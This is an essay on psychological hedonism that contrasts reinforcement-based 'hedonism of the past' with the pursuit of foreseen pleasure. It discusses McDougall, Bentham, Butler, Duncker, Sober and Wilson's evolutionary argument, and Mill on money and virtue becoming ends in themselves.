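# Hedonism of the past and hedonism of the future in theories of reinforcement

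## Two ways pleasure can explain an action

Psychological hedonism is the claim that pleasure and pain ultimately explain all human motivation. Someone can accept it without any view about what ought to motivate people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* treats it as an empirical thesis and separates it from ethical hedonism, on which only pleasure has value and only pain or displeasure has disvalue. Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian philosopher, asserted both in the opening lines of his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, where he wrote that pain and pleasure are "two sovereign masters" that point out what people ought to do and determine what they will do. Theories of reinforcement bear only on the psychological claim.

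Pleasure can explain an action in two ways. According to hedonism of the future, a person acts to get pleasure, or avoid pain, that she foresees. According to hedonism of the past, pleasure and pain that followed her earlier behaviour may have strengthened or weakened that behaviour, or the desire behind it, whatever she now aims at. The two are easy to confuse because someone who has enjoyed a thing usually expects to enjoy it again. They diverge when the past and the expected future differ, and this limits what anyone can infer from a history of rewards about the aims of an animal, a person or a trained computer program.

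A desire is instrumental if a person has it only because she believes its object will lead to something else, as with the desire for a bus ticket. It is ultimate if she wants the object for its own sake. Psychological hedonists accept that people want bus tickets, promotions and grandchildren. In the traditional version of the doctrine, they hold that all such desires are instrumental, and that the chain of reasons always ends in the person's own pleasure or relief from pain. They do not have to hold that people always succeed in acting on these motives. For this reason, an earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a modest claim about motivation rather than Bentham's bolder claim about action.

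The word "ultimately" in the definition is ambiguous. It can refer to a person's final reason, the thing for which she wants everything else, or to the first cause of her desire, the event without which she would not have had it. Pleasure is the final reason in hedonism of the future and the first cause in hedonism of the past, which could therefore be true of someone who had never made her own pleasure an aim.

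Psychologists have used two learning processes, association and reinforcement, to explain the effects of past experience. In association, ideas or feelings come to call each other up simply because they have occurred together, as the smell of coffee may bring back a particular kitchen. Reinforcement is the strengthening of a behaviour by what follows it. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike combined the two in his law of effect, which Leo Postman, in a review of work on the law, traces to associationism, hedonism and evolutionary theory. According to the law, which Appalachian State University's *Thorndike's Law of Effect* quotes in its 1911 wording, responses that bring satisfaction become more likely in the same situation and responses that bring discomfort become less likely.

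### McDougall's three hedonisms

William McDougall, a psychologist at Duke University, classified hedonist theories in *The Hormic Psychology* (1930) by when the pleasure occurs. He opposed all of them. In his own "hormic" view, inborn impulses towards goals such as food, mates and company drive all action, and pleasure is incidental to pursuing and reaching those goals. His classification also depends on a contrast between teleological explanation, which appeals to a goal that the agent foresees and desires, and mechanistic explanation, which he defined as explanation that makes no reference to the future.

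According to the hedonism of the past, pleasure that accompanies an activity "stamps in" the activity by altering the brain so that similar activity is more likely to recur under similar conditions. Pain has the opposite effect. McDougall found this theory in Thorndike and in the Harvard psychologist Leonard Troland, citing Troland's *The fundamentals of human motivation* (1928). McDougall classed it as strictly mechanistic, since the agent need not look ahead. Troland also called his own doctrine "hedonism of the past", and contrasted it with hedonisms of the present and the future in his chapter on motivation in *Psychologies of 1930*, a volume edited by Carl Murchison that also included McDougall's essay. Troland saw it as an advantage that his theory puts causes before their effects and does not need "final causes".

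This last argument is weaker than it looks, because a hedonist of the future does not have to claim that a future pleasure causes a present action. McDougall argued that purposes in general affect action through the present foresight of a future event as possible and desirable, not through the event itself. That foresight has earlier causes of its own. Both theories can therefore be consistent with causes preceding their effects, and they disagree about whether a representation of future pleasure is among the causes of an action.

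McDougall's second type, hedonism of the present, attributes action to the pleasure or pain of the moment. He thought it could be mechanistic or teleological. In the mechanistic form, the feeling that accompanies a process prolongs or modifies that process. In the teleological form, present pleasure prompts an effort to continue the activity and get more pleasure, while present pain prompts an effort to get rid of the pain, so this form involves some foresight.

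McDougall conceded that people try to prolong pleasant activities and get rid of pain, but he thought this accounts for no large share of what they do. Someone who strives for food, power, knowledge or revenge will commonly feel pleasure and pain along the way. These feelings may change the course of the striving, but he thought the striving comes first and does not depend on them. The Gestalt psychologist Karl Duncker remarked in *On Pleasure, Emotion, and Striving* (1941) that by allowing pleasure to sustain a striving, McDougall had made his theory less consistent and, to the same extent, truer to the facts. That seems fair, because a pleasant feeling that helps to keep an action going is one of its causes and more than a by-product.

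The remaining type is the traditional doctrine that people do everything to gain a foreseen pleasure or avoid a foreseen pain. McDougall called it thoroughly teleological and rejected it for two main reasons. First, people sometimes begin an action and carry it through while clearly expecting more pain than pleasure from it. Second, the theory cannot apply to animals, except possibly a few of the highest, so it would separate human from animal action in a way he thought inconsistent with evolution.

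In a footnote to the point about animals, he suggested that hedonists seem to have one theory covering both human beings and animals only because they confuse three different theories under the name "hedonism". They explain human action by pleasure that the person foresees, but they explain animal action by the after-effects of earlier pleasures, by present feeling, or by both.

McDougall named nobody in the note, and the charge does not apply to a writer who keeps to one kind throughout, as Troland largely did. Troland set reflexes aside but applied his hedonism of the past to deliberate human choice, and claimed that it fitted Joan of Arc as well as Edgar Allan Poe. Still, the confusion is real, and it can also run in the opposite direction. Someone with good evidence that pleasure stamped in a habit can easily but invalidly conclude that the creature with the habit is seeking pleasure.

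### A morning at the bakery

Suppose a woman stops at the same bakery every morning and enjoys the bread. One day, on her way there, a neighbour she trusts tells her that the flour has gone rancid and the bread is foul. She has not tasted the bad bread herself. Does she still go in?

If hedonism of the future is right, she walks past. She went for the pleasure she expected, and after the news she no longer expects it. She might still go in for some other pleasure, such as a chat with the baker, but the bread no longer gives her any reason to. If a shop across the road sells something she expects to enjoy as much, she should go there instead, without regret.

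According to the simplest hedonism of the past, she goes in. Hundreds of pleasant breakfasts have strengthened her response to that street and that door, and the neighbour's remark does not change that. The response should begin to weaken only after she has bitten into the bad bread, and perhaps only after several such mornings. Troland accepted consequences of this sort, writing that a man's past pleasures may lead him to decisions that are unpleasant now and offer no prospect of pleasure later.

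A defender of the view can avoid that prediction in two ways. The first is to say that if listening to neighbours has spared the woman bad meals before, then relief has strengthened her habit of listening, which may now outweigh her habit of going in. This is plausible, but if defenders have enough freedom to choose which habit was strengthened, the theory can fit either outcome. The second is to say that the pleasant breakfasts strengthened a desire, say for good bread, and not the movement of turning in at the door. A woman with that desire and the new information will walk past as promptly as someone seeking future pleasure. The philosopher Justin Garson has developed a modern theory along these lines, in which pleasure selects among desires, but the desires need not be for pleasure.

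Hedonism of the present does not settle what she will do, because that depends on how the warning makes her feel at the corner. She may go in if the smell from the door is as lovely as ever, but she walks on if the word "rancid" turns her stomach. The information affects her action only through the feeling it produces. A pleasant thought of bread also differs from a thought of pleasure, since picturing the loaf may be pleasant enough to move her even if she pictures only the loaf.

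McDougall would have described the case differently. He argued that when people say a man seeks the pleasures of the table, the man is really satisfying his appetite for food in the most pleasurable way, by choosing dishes he knows from experience to be good. Without the appetite there would be no pleasure. On this account, the woman at the corner is hungry, and she uses her memory of good breakfasts to choose where to eat. Once she hears about the flour, she is still hungry but goes to another shop.

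Hedonism of the future predicts the same behaviour, so the example cannot show whether she wanted pleasure or wanted bread fit to eat. If she walks past the door, that suggests that what she does depends on what she expects to get, rather than merely on a habit tied to the street.

### What caused a desire, and what the desire is for

A desire is always for something, which is called its object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a general feature of attitudes. Fear of dogs, for example, is about dogs, and a desire that something be so is about that state of affairs. The object of a desire need not have anything in common with its cause, which is whatever brought the desire about. Salted peanuts make a man thirsty, and he then wants water.

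Pleasure can be the cause of a desire, its object, both or neither. The woman may have acquired her taste for rye bread through years of enjoying it and now simply want rye, in which case pleasure caused the desire but bread is its object. Duncker also describes cases in which pleasure looks like the object, such as the gourmet who cultivates an appetite in order to exploit it, and a boy he knew who would stick a leg out of bed on cold nights because he so liked the feel of it getting warm again. Such cases make it hard to deny that people sometimes aim at pleasure, but they do not show that people always do. Duncker contrasts them with the mother who does not love and suffer for her children "in order to" enjoy them. She may enjoy them a great deal, and her enjoyment may even help to sustain her love, without being her aim.

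Duncker observed that a man asked what he enjoys or strives for may name the wine, the drinking of it, or the sensory experiences he has in drinking it. Even a desire for the experience is not yet a desire for pleasure as such, since he may want that taste and no other. Duncker quotes a comparison of Kant's that suggests a test. Someone who wants money to spend does not care whether the gold was dug from a mountain or washed from sand. Likewise, someone who wants only enjoyment cares how much pleasure a thing gives and for how long, but not where the pleasure comes from. So one can offer the woman at the bakery an equal pleasure from a different source. If she takes it gladly, that is some evidence that she wanted pleasure as such. If she insists on rye, either she wants something besides pleasure or she doubts that the substitute is as good, and one would have to rule out the doubt before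 drawing a conclusion.

Philosophers disagree about what pleasure is, which complicates the causal question. Many take it to be a feeling. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia*, Chris Heathwood instead holds that a sensory pleasure is a sensation that a person has while believing and desiring that she has it. If he is right, every sensory pleasure already involves a desire, so earlier sensory pleasure could strengthen desires and add new ones, but it could not be the source of all of them.

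The two questions need different evidence. To find out whether pleasure caused the woman's desire, one would ask whether she would want the bread if the earlier loaves had given her no pleasure. To find out what the desire is for, one would keep her history the same and change what she believes or what she is offered now. A complete record of the breakfasts she enjoyed would help identify the cause, but it would not show whether she now wants pleasure, rye bread, or only the next step of a routine.

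## The view that people act for pleasure they foresee

In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Bentham calls pleasure and pain our two sovereign masters and adds that a man may disown their rule in words but remains subject to it all the while. That remark leaves open how pleasure and pain control what people do. Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, points out that pleasure could do so by reinforcing some of people's desires and not others, without being what they aim at. But Bentham meant something else, since he wrote in his chapter on motives that a man governed by any motive must look beyond his act to its consequences.

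### Bentham's chain of motives

Bentham thought that people use the word "motive" for two things without noticing. A motive "in prospect" is a possible future event that a person hopes for or dreads. A motive "in esse" (Latin for "in being") already exists when the person acts. In his example, a fire breaks out in your neighbour's house, you fear that it will spread, and you run out of your own. The fire next door, your belief that it will spread and the pain you feel at the thought of burning all exist now. The burning of your house and the pain you would feel in the flames are only in prospect, and you will never feel that pain if you get out in time.

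According to Bentham, the present uneasiness at the thought of burning is closest to the act. But he put the foreseen pain first in the chain that leads to the act, because the uneasiness would not exist without it. In his view, the chain always starts with a pleasure that the person expects the act to produce or prolong, or a pain that she expects it to prevent or end.

On this account, a present state of mind causes the running, but the aim of the running is in the future. P. J. Kelly read Bentham differently, claiming that his hedonism concerned the causes of action and not its goals. Sprigge (1999), in *The Relation between Jeremy Bentham's Psychological, and his Ethical, Hedonism*, objects that if the pursuit of pleasure causes every voluntary act, then pleasure is the goal of every such act. Kelly's reading would be a different doctrine only if he had meant the pleasure and pain that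 the agent feels at the time of acting. The fire example supports Sprigge, since the person's uneasiness depends on what they expect to suffer.

The example also shows how beliefs affect what people do. Suppose a bystander tells you that some woodwork joins the two houses and has caught fire. She has changed only what you believe, but the new belief makes you more uneasy, and the uneasiness moves you to act. Bentham thought that people often influence one another in this way when they give reasons.

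Bentham matched a motive to each kind of pleasure and pain. Hunger belongs to the pleasures of the palate, "pecuniary interest" to those of wealth, good-will to those of sympathy and ill-will to those of antipathy. A boy who steals a cake and a boy who buys one have the same motive, although people condemn only the thief's. Someone who saves a starving man acts from good-will. In *A Table of the Springs of Action*, Bentham held that sympathy involves an interest as truly as any other motive, so no human act is strictly disinterested. He did not think this made everyone selfish in the everyday sense or reduced the merit of a kind act.

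Bentham thought that a kind person's ultimate end is his own good. Sprigge quotes a note in which Bentham supports this by saying that a man's pleasures and pains of sympathy are as much his own as any others. That is true, but it does not show that the man helps others for the sake of the pleasure.

### From one desire to many

A theory with a single ultimate desire has to explain why people seem to want so many things. Garson calls the traditional view "inferential hedonism" because its answer is that people reason their way from the one desire to the others. For a woman with a sick friend, the steps might run as follows:

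1. She wants pleasure and freedom from pain for their own sake, and wants nothing else in that way.
2. She believes that a warm meal would give her pleasure, so she wants a warm meal.
3. She believes that money would buy the meal, so she wants money, and then the overtime that would earn it.
4. Her friend's illness distresses her and she misses his company. She believes that his recovery would end the distress and bring back the company, so she wants him to recover.
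5. She believes that he will recover only if he takes his medicine, so she wants him to take it.

Most of the beliefs in such a chain are about causes, but Garson allows for others, such as the belief that health is part of happiness and not just a means to it. The woman also doesn't have to go through the steps consciously each time.

She really does desire the friend's recovery itself. *Butler's Stone* (Tilley, 2018) distinguishes this "intrinsic" hedonism from a "reductive" kind, on which someone who seems to want a new watch really wants only the pleasure she connects with owning it. The reductive kind has few if any published defenders. The difference matters because some familiar counterexamples count against only the reductive kind. Joseph Butler and David Hume pointed out that people desire esteem, knowledge, fame and revenge. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a hedonist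 can accept that people have all of these desires and reply that they have them only because they expect pleasure from these things.

False beliefs do no harm to the view either. A man who steps under a scalding shower gets pain, but he expected pleasant warmth. What the view does exclude is a desire that outlives the belief supporting it. If the woman became convinced that her friend's recovery would make no difference to how she felt, she should stop wanting it, just as she would stop wanting money that nobody would accept. (John Stuart Mill broke with Bentham at this point, arguing that people can come to want money for itself.)

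Hedonists often defend the view as simple, since it explains motivation with one ultimate desire rather than many. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that an ingenious person could instead trace every motive to survival or self-improvement and claim the same simplicity. How well the view explains particular cases matters more than its simplicity.

### Duncker's hedonist and his opponent

Duncker, who was not a hedonist, provides the best collection of cases on the hedonist's side. He wrote a debate between a hedonist and a "hormist", his name for someone who thinks that pleasure arises when people succeed in striving for something other than pleasure. He tried to make each speaker as intelligent as he could.

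His hedonist had met a little girl who was crying because she would not get to go on a ride. She took a piece of candy and was happy again. The ride and the candy had nothing in common except that both were pleasant, which suggests that she had wanted pleasure from the ride. The hedonist admits that she may have forgotten the ride, but adds that adults often accept such substitutes without forgetting what they first wanted. They do, though sometimes with regret. Someone who goes to the cinema because a concert has sold out may enjoy the film and still wish she had heard the music.

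The gourmet who cultivates an appetite is harder for opponents of this view to explain. If pleasure were only a by-product of getting food, he would have no reason to make himself hungry when he could eat now. He wants the appetite for the enjoyment of satisfying it. Duncker's hedonist pairs him with an awkward guest at a party of old friends, who tries to join in and finds failing so unpleasant that he destroys his own wish to belong. It is hard to see what either man could be after except pleasure or relief from displeasure.

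The hedonist also describes a man who works hard for a great reward without knowing what it will be. The man cannot be acting on an appetite for any particular thing, so it seems that only the pleasure he expects can move him. Duncker took this case from Butler, the best-known critic of hedonism. It is weaker evidence for hedonism than the case of the gourmet, because a man who is told that a reward is great learns that he will be glad to have it, and he might be glad of it for his daughter's sake. Even the hedonist concedes that the man may unconsciously be picturing the reward in terms of all his appetites.

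The hormist first points to activities that need no thought of pleasure, such as breathing or smiling at a friend. He adds that most purposeful activity goes into securing a livelihood, where pleasure could at best be a remote aim. He explains unsought pleasures by supposing that people have strivings they do not notice. For example, an unfamiliar flavour may please someone because their body needs something in the food. He admits that he is "pretty generous" in supposing such strivings.

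Duncker thought that none of the hormist's factual points contradicted the hedonist's. This seems right if each claims only that people sometimes act as he describes. But psychological hedonism is a claim about all human motivation, so a single clear case of someone who wants something other than pleasure for its own sake would refute it, even though the gourmet can show that people sometimes want things for the sake of pleasure.

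### Butler's stone

In his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726), Butler, an Anglican clergyman and later a bishop, gave a general argument that there are many such cases. He claimed that particular appetites are for external things, not for the pleasure they bring, because the pleasure depends on the appetite. If people had no more appetite for one thing than another, they would enjoy eating food no more than swallowing a stone.

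The premise of Tilley's version of the argument is that some external things please us only because they fulfil a desire we already had for them. The conclusion is that we sometimes desire external things themselves. "External" here covers everything except one's own pleasure. The premise is limited to some external things because a cool breeze or a sunset can please a person who had no wish for it.

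Sober (1992) objects that Butler's premises concern what people want, while hedonism concerns why they want it. A woman might want to win a chess tournament because she expects that winning would delight her. If she wins, she is delighted because she wanted to win, as Butler said she would be, but she wanted to win because she expected delight, as the hedonist says. Butler has shown that some pleasures come after desires, which is compatible with hedonism because the hedonist claims only that the expectation of pleasure comes before them.

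Henry Home, Lord Kames, a Scottish judge, tried to close this gap in 1751. He argued that a kind deed can gratify only someone who wants to do it, so nobody can expect that gratification before having the desire. Tilley shows that this does not follow. If a trusted friend recommends something, or if it resembles things a person has enjoyed before, she can expect to enjoy it before she wants it. Such evidence may be strong, so Kames's argument fails even if it is limited to well-founded expectations.

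One might still wonder whether the chess player would be delighted to win if she cared about winning only for the delight. McDougall made a similar point about fame. He argued that a meek man will not respond to even the most glowing description of its delights, and would not enjoy fame even if it came to him as a gift. This describes people convincingly, but the hedonist can reply that the meek man's nature is such that applause does not please him, and that he knows it. To answer this, Butler would have to show that the pleasure depends on wanting the thing for its own sake, and a hedonist will not grant a premise so close to Butler's conclusion.

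Tilley concludes that the argument has a more limited use, because its premise, if true, blocks an inference to hedonism that many people find tempting. Someone who notices that satisfied desires usually bring pleasure may take this as evidence that people wanted the pleasure all along. But if the pleasure comes from getting what one wanted, people who wanted food, victory or a friend's recovery for its own sake would usually feel it too.

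### Acting in the expectation of pain

McDougall objected that people sometimes act while clearly expecting more pain than pleasure. This is more direct than Butler's argument because it concerns the expectation itself, but not every such case refutes the view. A patient having a tooth pulled expects more pain than pleasure from the visit, but less pain than if she kept the tooth, and Bentham counted preventing pain among people's aims. A real counterexample has to be someone who expects a worse balance of pleasure and pain than she would get by doing something else.

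McDougall's examples include a man who sacrifices his pleasures for fame he knows will come only after his death. Duncker's hormist gives a clearer example, an atheist who shoots a dictator to save his nation, certain that he will die for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds a dying person who fights to stay alive while expecting much pain and little or no pleasure.

Hedonists usually respond by redescribing the person's motive. Perhaps a soldier who dies for her comrades expects a joyful afterlife, or half a second of pleasure in her own heroism. The atheist expects no afterlife, and half a second of pleasure seems too little reason to give up decades of life. A hedonist can reply that those decades would have been wretched, because the atheist could not have borne to watch what the dictator did.

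Suppose someone offers him a drug that would remove all his distress and let him live contentedly under the regime. If he meant to shoot the dictator to escape his own distress, he should take the drug instead. It is hard to believe that every such man would take it. Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which Garson calls the best-known problem for inferential hedonism, raises the same doubt on a larger scale. The machine would give a person all the experiences of a good life while she floated in a tank, and Nozick thought people care about more than the experiences.

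The hedonist may say that the assassin refuses because the thought of taking the drug disgusts him now. This could well be true, but it explains his refusal by a present feeling rather than by the balance of pleasure he foresees, which replaces hedonism of the future with hedonism of the present. Bentham could not make this reply, because in his chain a present uneasiness gets its force from a pain still to come, and the assassin expects the drug to prevent that pain.

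The Stanford Encyclopedia also raises the worry that a doctrine that can explain any case in this way may be untestable. If a wrestler goes to training that she thinks will damage her knees, the hedonist finds a hidden pleasure in it, and if she stays at home with a plate of linguine, he can explain that too. The objection is fair against anyone who supplies the pleasure after hearing what she did, but it has less force against a hedonist who says beforehand what the wrestler expects from each option and accepts the result.

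Medical evidence comes close to such a test. Some people with Parkinson's disease who abuse L-DOPA, a drug the brain converts into dopamine, compulsively want more of it although they do not enjoy it much, and they may recognise this. Garson thinks these patients are a problem for inferential hedonism but do not refute it. He thinks a decisive refutation would need a well-documented case of someone who strongly wants something while believing it will bring no pleasure at all, and he knows of none.

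### Two designs for a parent

In *Unto Others* (1998), Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson asked which kind of motivation natural selection was more likely to produce, rather than looking for a single convincing case. Their argument, as Garson presents it, starts from the fact that natural selection has led parents typically to care for their children. Selection could have done this by giving parents an ultimate desire for their children's welfare. Or it could have given them ultimate desires only about their own pleasure and pain, and made caring for children pleasant. Sober and Wilson call the first design altruistic and the second hedonistic. A mixture would count as altruistic, because the hedonist claims that there are no ultimate desires of the first kind.

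They compared the designs on three criteria:

- **Availability.** Selection can favour a design only if the right variations occur. Both designs use the same equipment, a mind with beliefs and desires, so Sober and Wilson thought that one would have been as available to our ancestors as the other.
- **Energetic cost.** The designs differ in what the desires are about, and there is no reason to think that wanting someone else to eat ice cream burns more calories than wanting to eat it oneself.
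- **Reliability.** The altruistic parent needs to notice that the child is in trouble and know what would help. The hedonistic parent needs all of that and also the belief that helping will make her feel better.

The argument is that a hedonist would care for a child less reliably than an altruist. Suppose that a parent notices a child's need 95 per cent of the time, and that the belief about pleasure, which only the hedonist needs in order to act, is in place on 98 per cent of those occasions. The altruist then responds 95 per cent of the time and the hedonist about 93 per cent. The figures are invented, but any chance that the belief is missing makes the hedonist less reliable. A hedonist who is kept awake by her baby's crying, and wants only to stop suffering from it, could also use earplugs instead of helping the baby.

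The philosopher Stephen Stich made two replies. The first is that natural selection does not always produce the better of two designs. Garson accepts this but answers that the argument was only meant as one piece of evidence among others. The second is that no contrary evidence might be able to change a parent's belief that caring for her child will bring her pleasure. Stich calls such states "sub-doxastic", meaning that they lie below the level of ordinary belief. A hedonistic parent with such a belief would never lose her reason to care for the child, so she would be as reliable as the altruist and selection would not favor either.

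Garson replies that this narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Stich's parent still has a desire for her own pleasure, a fixed belief, and a resulting desire for the child's welfare, whereas the altruist has only that last desire. A mutation could prevent the fixed belief from developing, and even a very small difference in fitness can matter over a long enough time.

This answer is weaker than the argument it defends. A design with more parts does not necessarily fail more often, since two sturdy parts may outlast one fragile one, and a mutation could also prevent the altruist's desire from developing. Our ancestors presumably enjoyed food and warmth long before they had elaborate beliefs about their children. If so, attaching pleasure to one more activity may have been an easier change than creating a new ultimate desire, and the two designs would not have been equally available. Garson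 calls the evolutionary argument strong but defeasible evidence for altruism, but it seems only suggestive.

Stich's reply creates a problem for hedonists too. People lose an ordinary instrumental desire when they lose the belief it depends on, as when the woman at the bakery hears about the flour and walks past. But Stich's parent would go on caring for her sick child exactly as before, even if she learned that the illness would bring her nothing but years of misery. According to the theory, she still aims at pleasure, but nothing she learns about pleasure can change what she does for the child, so an observer could not distinguish her by her conduct from a parent who wants the child to be well for its own sake.

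## Mill on money and virtue desired for themselves

John Stuart Mill thought that people often begin by wanting a thing for the pleasure it brings, and that long experience can lead them to want it for itself and sometimes to keep pursuing it after the pleasure has stopped. His main examples were money and virtue. His explanation of stubborn desires doesn't require a belief that is immune to evidence, like the one that keeps Stich's parent caring for her child.

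Mill's father, James Mill, trained him from early childhood to continue the work of Bentham's movement, and Mill remained a utilitarian in ethics all his life. But he rejected so much of the movement's psychology that his father came to see him as a defector, according to David Brink in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*. Mill's objections to that psychology drew on ideas that were about a century old.

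### From Gay to James Mill

In 1731 John Gay, an English clergyman, published an essay on the foundations of virtue. Lustila (2018), in *John Gay and the Birth of Utilitarianism*, argues that Gay was the first utilitarian, because no earlier modern philosopher had taken universal happiness as the aim of moral action. To explain why anyone would pursue that aim, Gay argued that people acquire benevolent motives by associating the idea of their own happiness with the happiness of others.

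Gay needed this answer because he rejected the "moral sense", an inborn faculty to which Francis Hutcheson attributed people's approval of kindness. Gay accepted that people often approve of a kind act without thinking of their own advantage. He thought they had once seen an advantage and had since forgotten it, and he compared them to lovers of money. A man first notices what money can do for him, so he enjoys having it and tries to get more. In time he forgets the steps between money and happiness and associates the two directly, and he may end up hoarding money he has no thought of using.

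The physician David Hartley, in the preface to *Observations on Man* (1749), recalled hearing about eighteen years earlier that Gay thought all our "intellectual" pleasures and pains could come from association. This prompted Hartley to begin working on the subject. Ernest Albee, in *A History of English Utilitarianism* (1902), credits Hartley with the first systematic version of the theory, but finds Hartley's book clumsy and its account of the brain fanciful.

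On Hartley's account, a sensation is a vibration in the white matter of the brain and nerves. Frequently repeated vibrations leave a tendency to fainter ones, which he called "vibratiuncles" and matched with ideas. When several of these become linked, the person has a complex idea. The physiology is wrong, but the scheme helps show how association differs from reinforcement. For Hartley, repetition leaves the trace in the brain, and a pleasure is just one of the things a person may come to connect with others, whereas in Thorndike's "stamping in" the pleasure itself makes the change.

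James Mill used association to explain what a motive is. Someone who looks forward to breakfast connects the idea of the pleasure with the food that will cause it. If he also connects the pleasure with something he could do to bring it about, he has a motive. This is hedonism of the future, with association as its mechanism. But association could also undermine the doctrine, because once a person connects the means with the pleasure firmly enough, the thought of the means may attract him before he thinks of the pleasure.

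Association might explain how some desires arise, but not all. David Hume at first used association to explain sympathy, as Albee notes, but later gave up the attempt and accepted that people have some benevolence by nature. John Stuart Mill was also cautious on this point, and in *A System of Logic* (1843) he declined to inquire whether all voluntary actions start out as conscious means to pleasure.

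### How money becomes an end

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill set out to prove that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end. He thought the only possible evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it, so he had to show that they desire nothing except happiness. But he admitted that people obviously desire other things, such as virtue, and he used the example of money to explain how both claims could be true.

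Mill began by claiming that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of shiny pebbles. A young clerk in his first job, for example, wants his wages because they will pay for coal, hot dinners and evenings at the theatre. If everything were free, he would have no reason to collect coins.

Over the years, a person uses money almost every time he gets something he wants, and he comes to connect the thought of it with warmth, food, music and not having to worry about the rent. Mill said power and fame attract people so strongly because they help with nearly every other wish, and people therefore associate them with everything they desire. The same explanation fits money, and it would also explain why misers hoard coins rather than bus tickets, which are good for only one thing.

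Then the clerk begins to enjoy having money for its own sake. He enjoys looking over his savings, and a loss hurts him even if he would never have missed what the money could buy. Finally, his desire to have money outgrows his desire to spend it. In old age he has lost his appetite for rich food and no longer goes to the theatre, but he wants money more than ever. Mill treated this last change as the sign that someone wants money for itself. A man who wanted it only for what it buys should want less of it as his other desires fade.

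That is a good sign but not a conclusive one. An old man may save because he fears a long illness, or because he likes knowing that he could buy things even if he never does. To find out, one could tell him that the government will cancel all banknotes tomorrow and give nothing in exchange. If he goes on counting his notes as happily as before, he wanted the notes. Most misers would probably be horrified, which suggests that they care about what money could buy. Even so, a man might want the power to buy things for its own sake, with no plan to use it and no fear that he will need it. This would still be a means that has become an end, though a slightly different one from the coins that Mill described. (Psychologists later used tokens as a stand-in for money in experiments.)

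Mill chose money over his other examples because nobody would argue that people wanted money for itself from the start. Someone could argue this about power and fame, which seem to bring some pleasure immediately.

### Virtue as part of happiness

In Mill's view, people come to desire virtue for itself in the same way. At first they want it only because it leads to pleasure and, above all, protects them from pain. A boy might tell the truth at first because his parents punish lies and praise honesty. Later he is pleased with himself when he has been honest and ashamed when he has lied, even if nobody will find out. Mill thought anyone who loves virtue for itself feels pleasure in having it or pain in lacking it, and usually both. Someone who felt neither would want virtue only for its other benefits to himself or to people he cared about.

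The love of money, power or fame often makes a person harmful to others, while the love of virtue makes him a blessing to them. A utilitarian should therefore tolerate the other acquired desires as long as they don't do more harm than good, but encourage the love of virtue as much as possible. Mill even thought that a mind is not in the right state, from a utilitarian point of view, unless it loves virtue for its own sake.

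Mill called virtue a "part" of happiness to deny that happiness is a separate thing that virtue leads to. Swimming, similarly, is part of a seaside holiday rather than a means to having one, and someone can want to swim without thinking about the holiday as a whole. Mill held that people likewise want music or health for itself, not as a contribution to their total happiness. Virtue becomes part of a person's happiness only once they come to love it.

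This allowed Mill to say that people desire virtue for itself and also that they desire nothing but happiness. The second claim risks being empty, because if whatever a person wants for its own sake counts as part of her happiness simply because she wants it, no desire could be a counterexample. Mill tried to make it a substantive claim by arguing that desiring a thing for itself and finding it pleasant are the same psychological fact under two names, and that nobody can desire anything except in proportion as the idea of it is pleasant. He treated this as a question of fact that people could settle by practised self-observation and by observing others.

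Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), saw an ambiguity here. If "pleasant" means only that a thing attracts the will, it is a tautology that people desire what is pleasant. But if pleasure is a kind of feeling, it is debatable whether people always aim at it. Mill wrote that his principle was so obvious that he expected hardly anyone to dispute it, though only the tautology is that obvious. His appeal to self-observation has the same weakness, because a person who observes that everything she wants appeals to her has confirmed little more than the tautology.

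### Habit after the pleasure has gone

Mill expected another objection, that a person of settled virtue carries out her purposes without thinking of the pleasure they will bring, and keeps to them even if that pleasure dwindles or is outweighed by the pain of pursuing them. He accepted this but replied that it concerns the will, not desire. Desire, as he used the word, is a passive state of feeling, while will produces action. Will starts as an offshoot of desire but can become independent of it, so that people sometimes desire a thing only because they already will it.

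Mill thought that habit separates will from desire, in bad and indifferent conduct as well as good. A person may act from habit without noticing until afterwards. She may act from habit consciously but against her own considered preference, as people with harmful habits often do. Or the habit may carry out what she intends on the whole, as in a person of confirmed virtue.

Mill had given a more detailed account in book VI of the *Logic*, where he discusses the causes of human action. Through association, people come to desire a means without thinking of the end, until they do the action with no motive beyond it. He acknowledged that a hedonist could object that the action has itself become pleasant, and that the person now looks forward to the pleasure of doing it. Mill granted this, but replied that someone who has grown used to willing an action because it is pleasant will eventually go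 on willing it without regard to whether it is pleasant. He may have stopped enjoying it, and perhaps stopped expecting to enjoy anything that comes of it.

Mill gave two examples of people who act from habit rather than for pleasure. Some people keep up harmful excesses that they no longer enjoy. A moral hero perseveres in his chosen course even though his satisfaction in doing right, which Mill thought real, falls far short of making up for his suffering. Mill called a habit of willing a "purpose", and said that a person has a confirmed character only when her purposes no longer depend on the pleasures and pains from which they grew.

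Mill's accounts in the two books are not quite consistent. In the *Logic*, he says that a person who has stopped finding pleasure in an action still desires it, and does it for that reason. In *Utilitarianism*, he says that nobody can desire a thing unless the idea of it is pleasant, and he attributes the persistence of the action to will. One could reconcile the accounts by supposing that the thought of a drink still pleases the drinker although he knows that the drink itself will not. That may be true of some drinkers, but a similar explanation is less plausible for a hero on his way to prison, so Mill needs the separate will to explain why the hero acts.

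These passages also contain a theory of moral training. Mill thought that when a person's will to do right is weak and often yields to temptation, the only way to strengthen it is to make the person desire virtue. This can be done by associating right action with pleasure and wrong action with pain, or by making the person experience the pleasure and pain that naturally go with them. Once the will is firm, the person acts without thinking of pleasure or pain. Mill called will "the child of desire" and held that when desire no longer governs it, habit does.

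People can also train themselves. In the *Logic*, Mill argued that a person cannot simply will to be different, but can put herself in circumstances that will change her, much as her teachers once did. Her wish to change usually comes from experience, such as the painful results of her previous character, or from a strong feeling of admiration.

Mill valued the independence of the will as a means, not as good in itself, because pleasant associations are too unreliable to keep people honest and others need to be able to count on their honesty. The trainer therefore uses pleasure and pain to produce someone who no longer acts for either. If this training ever works, a person's history of rewards does not determine what she now aims at.

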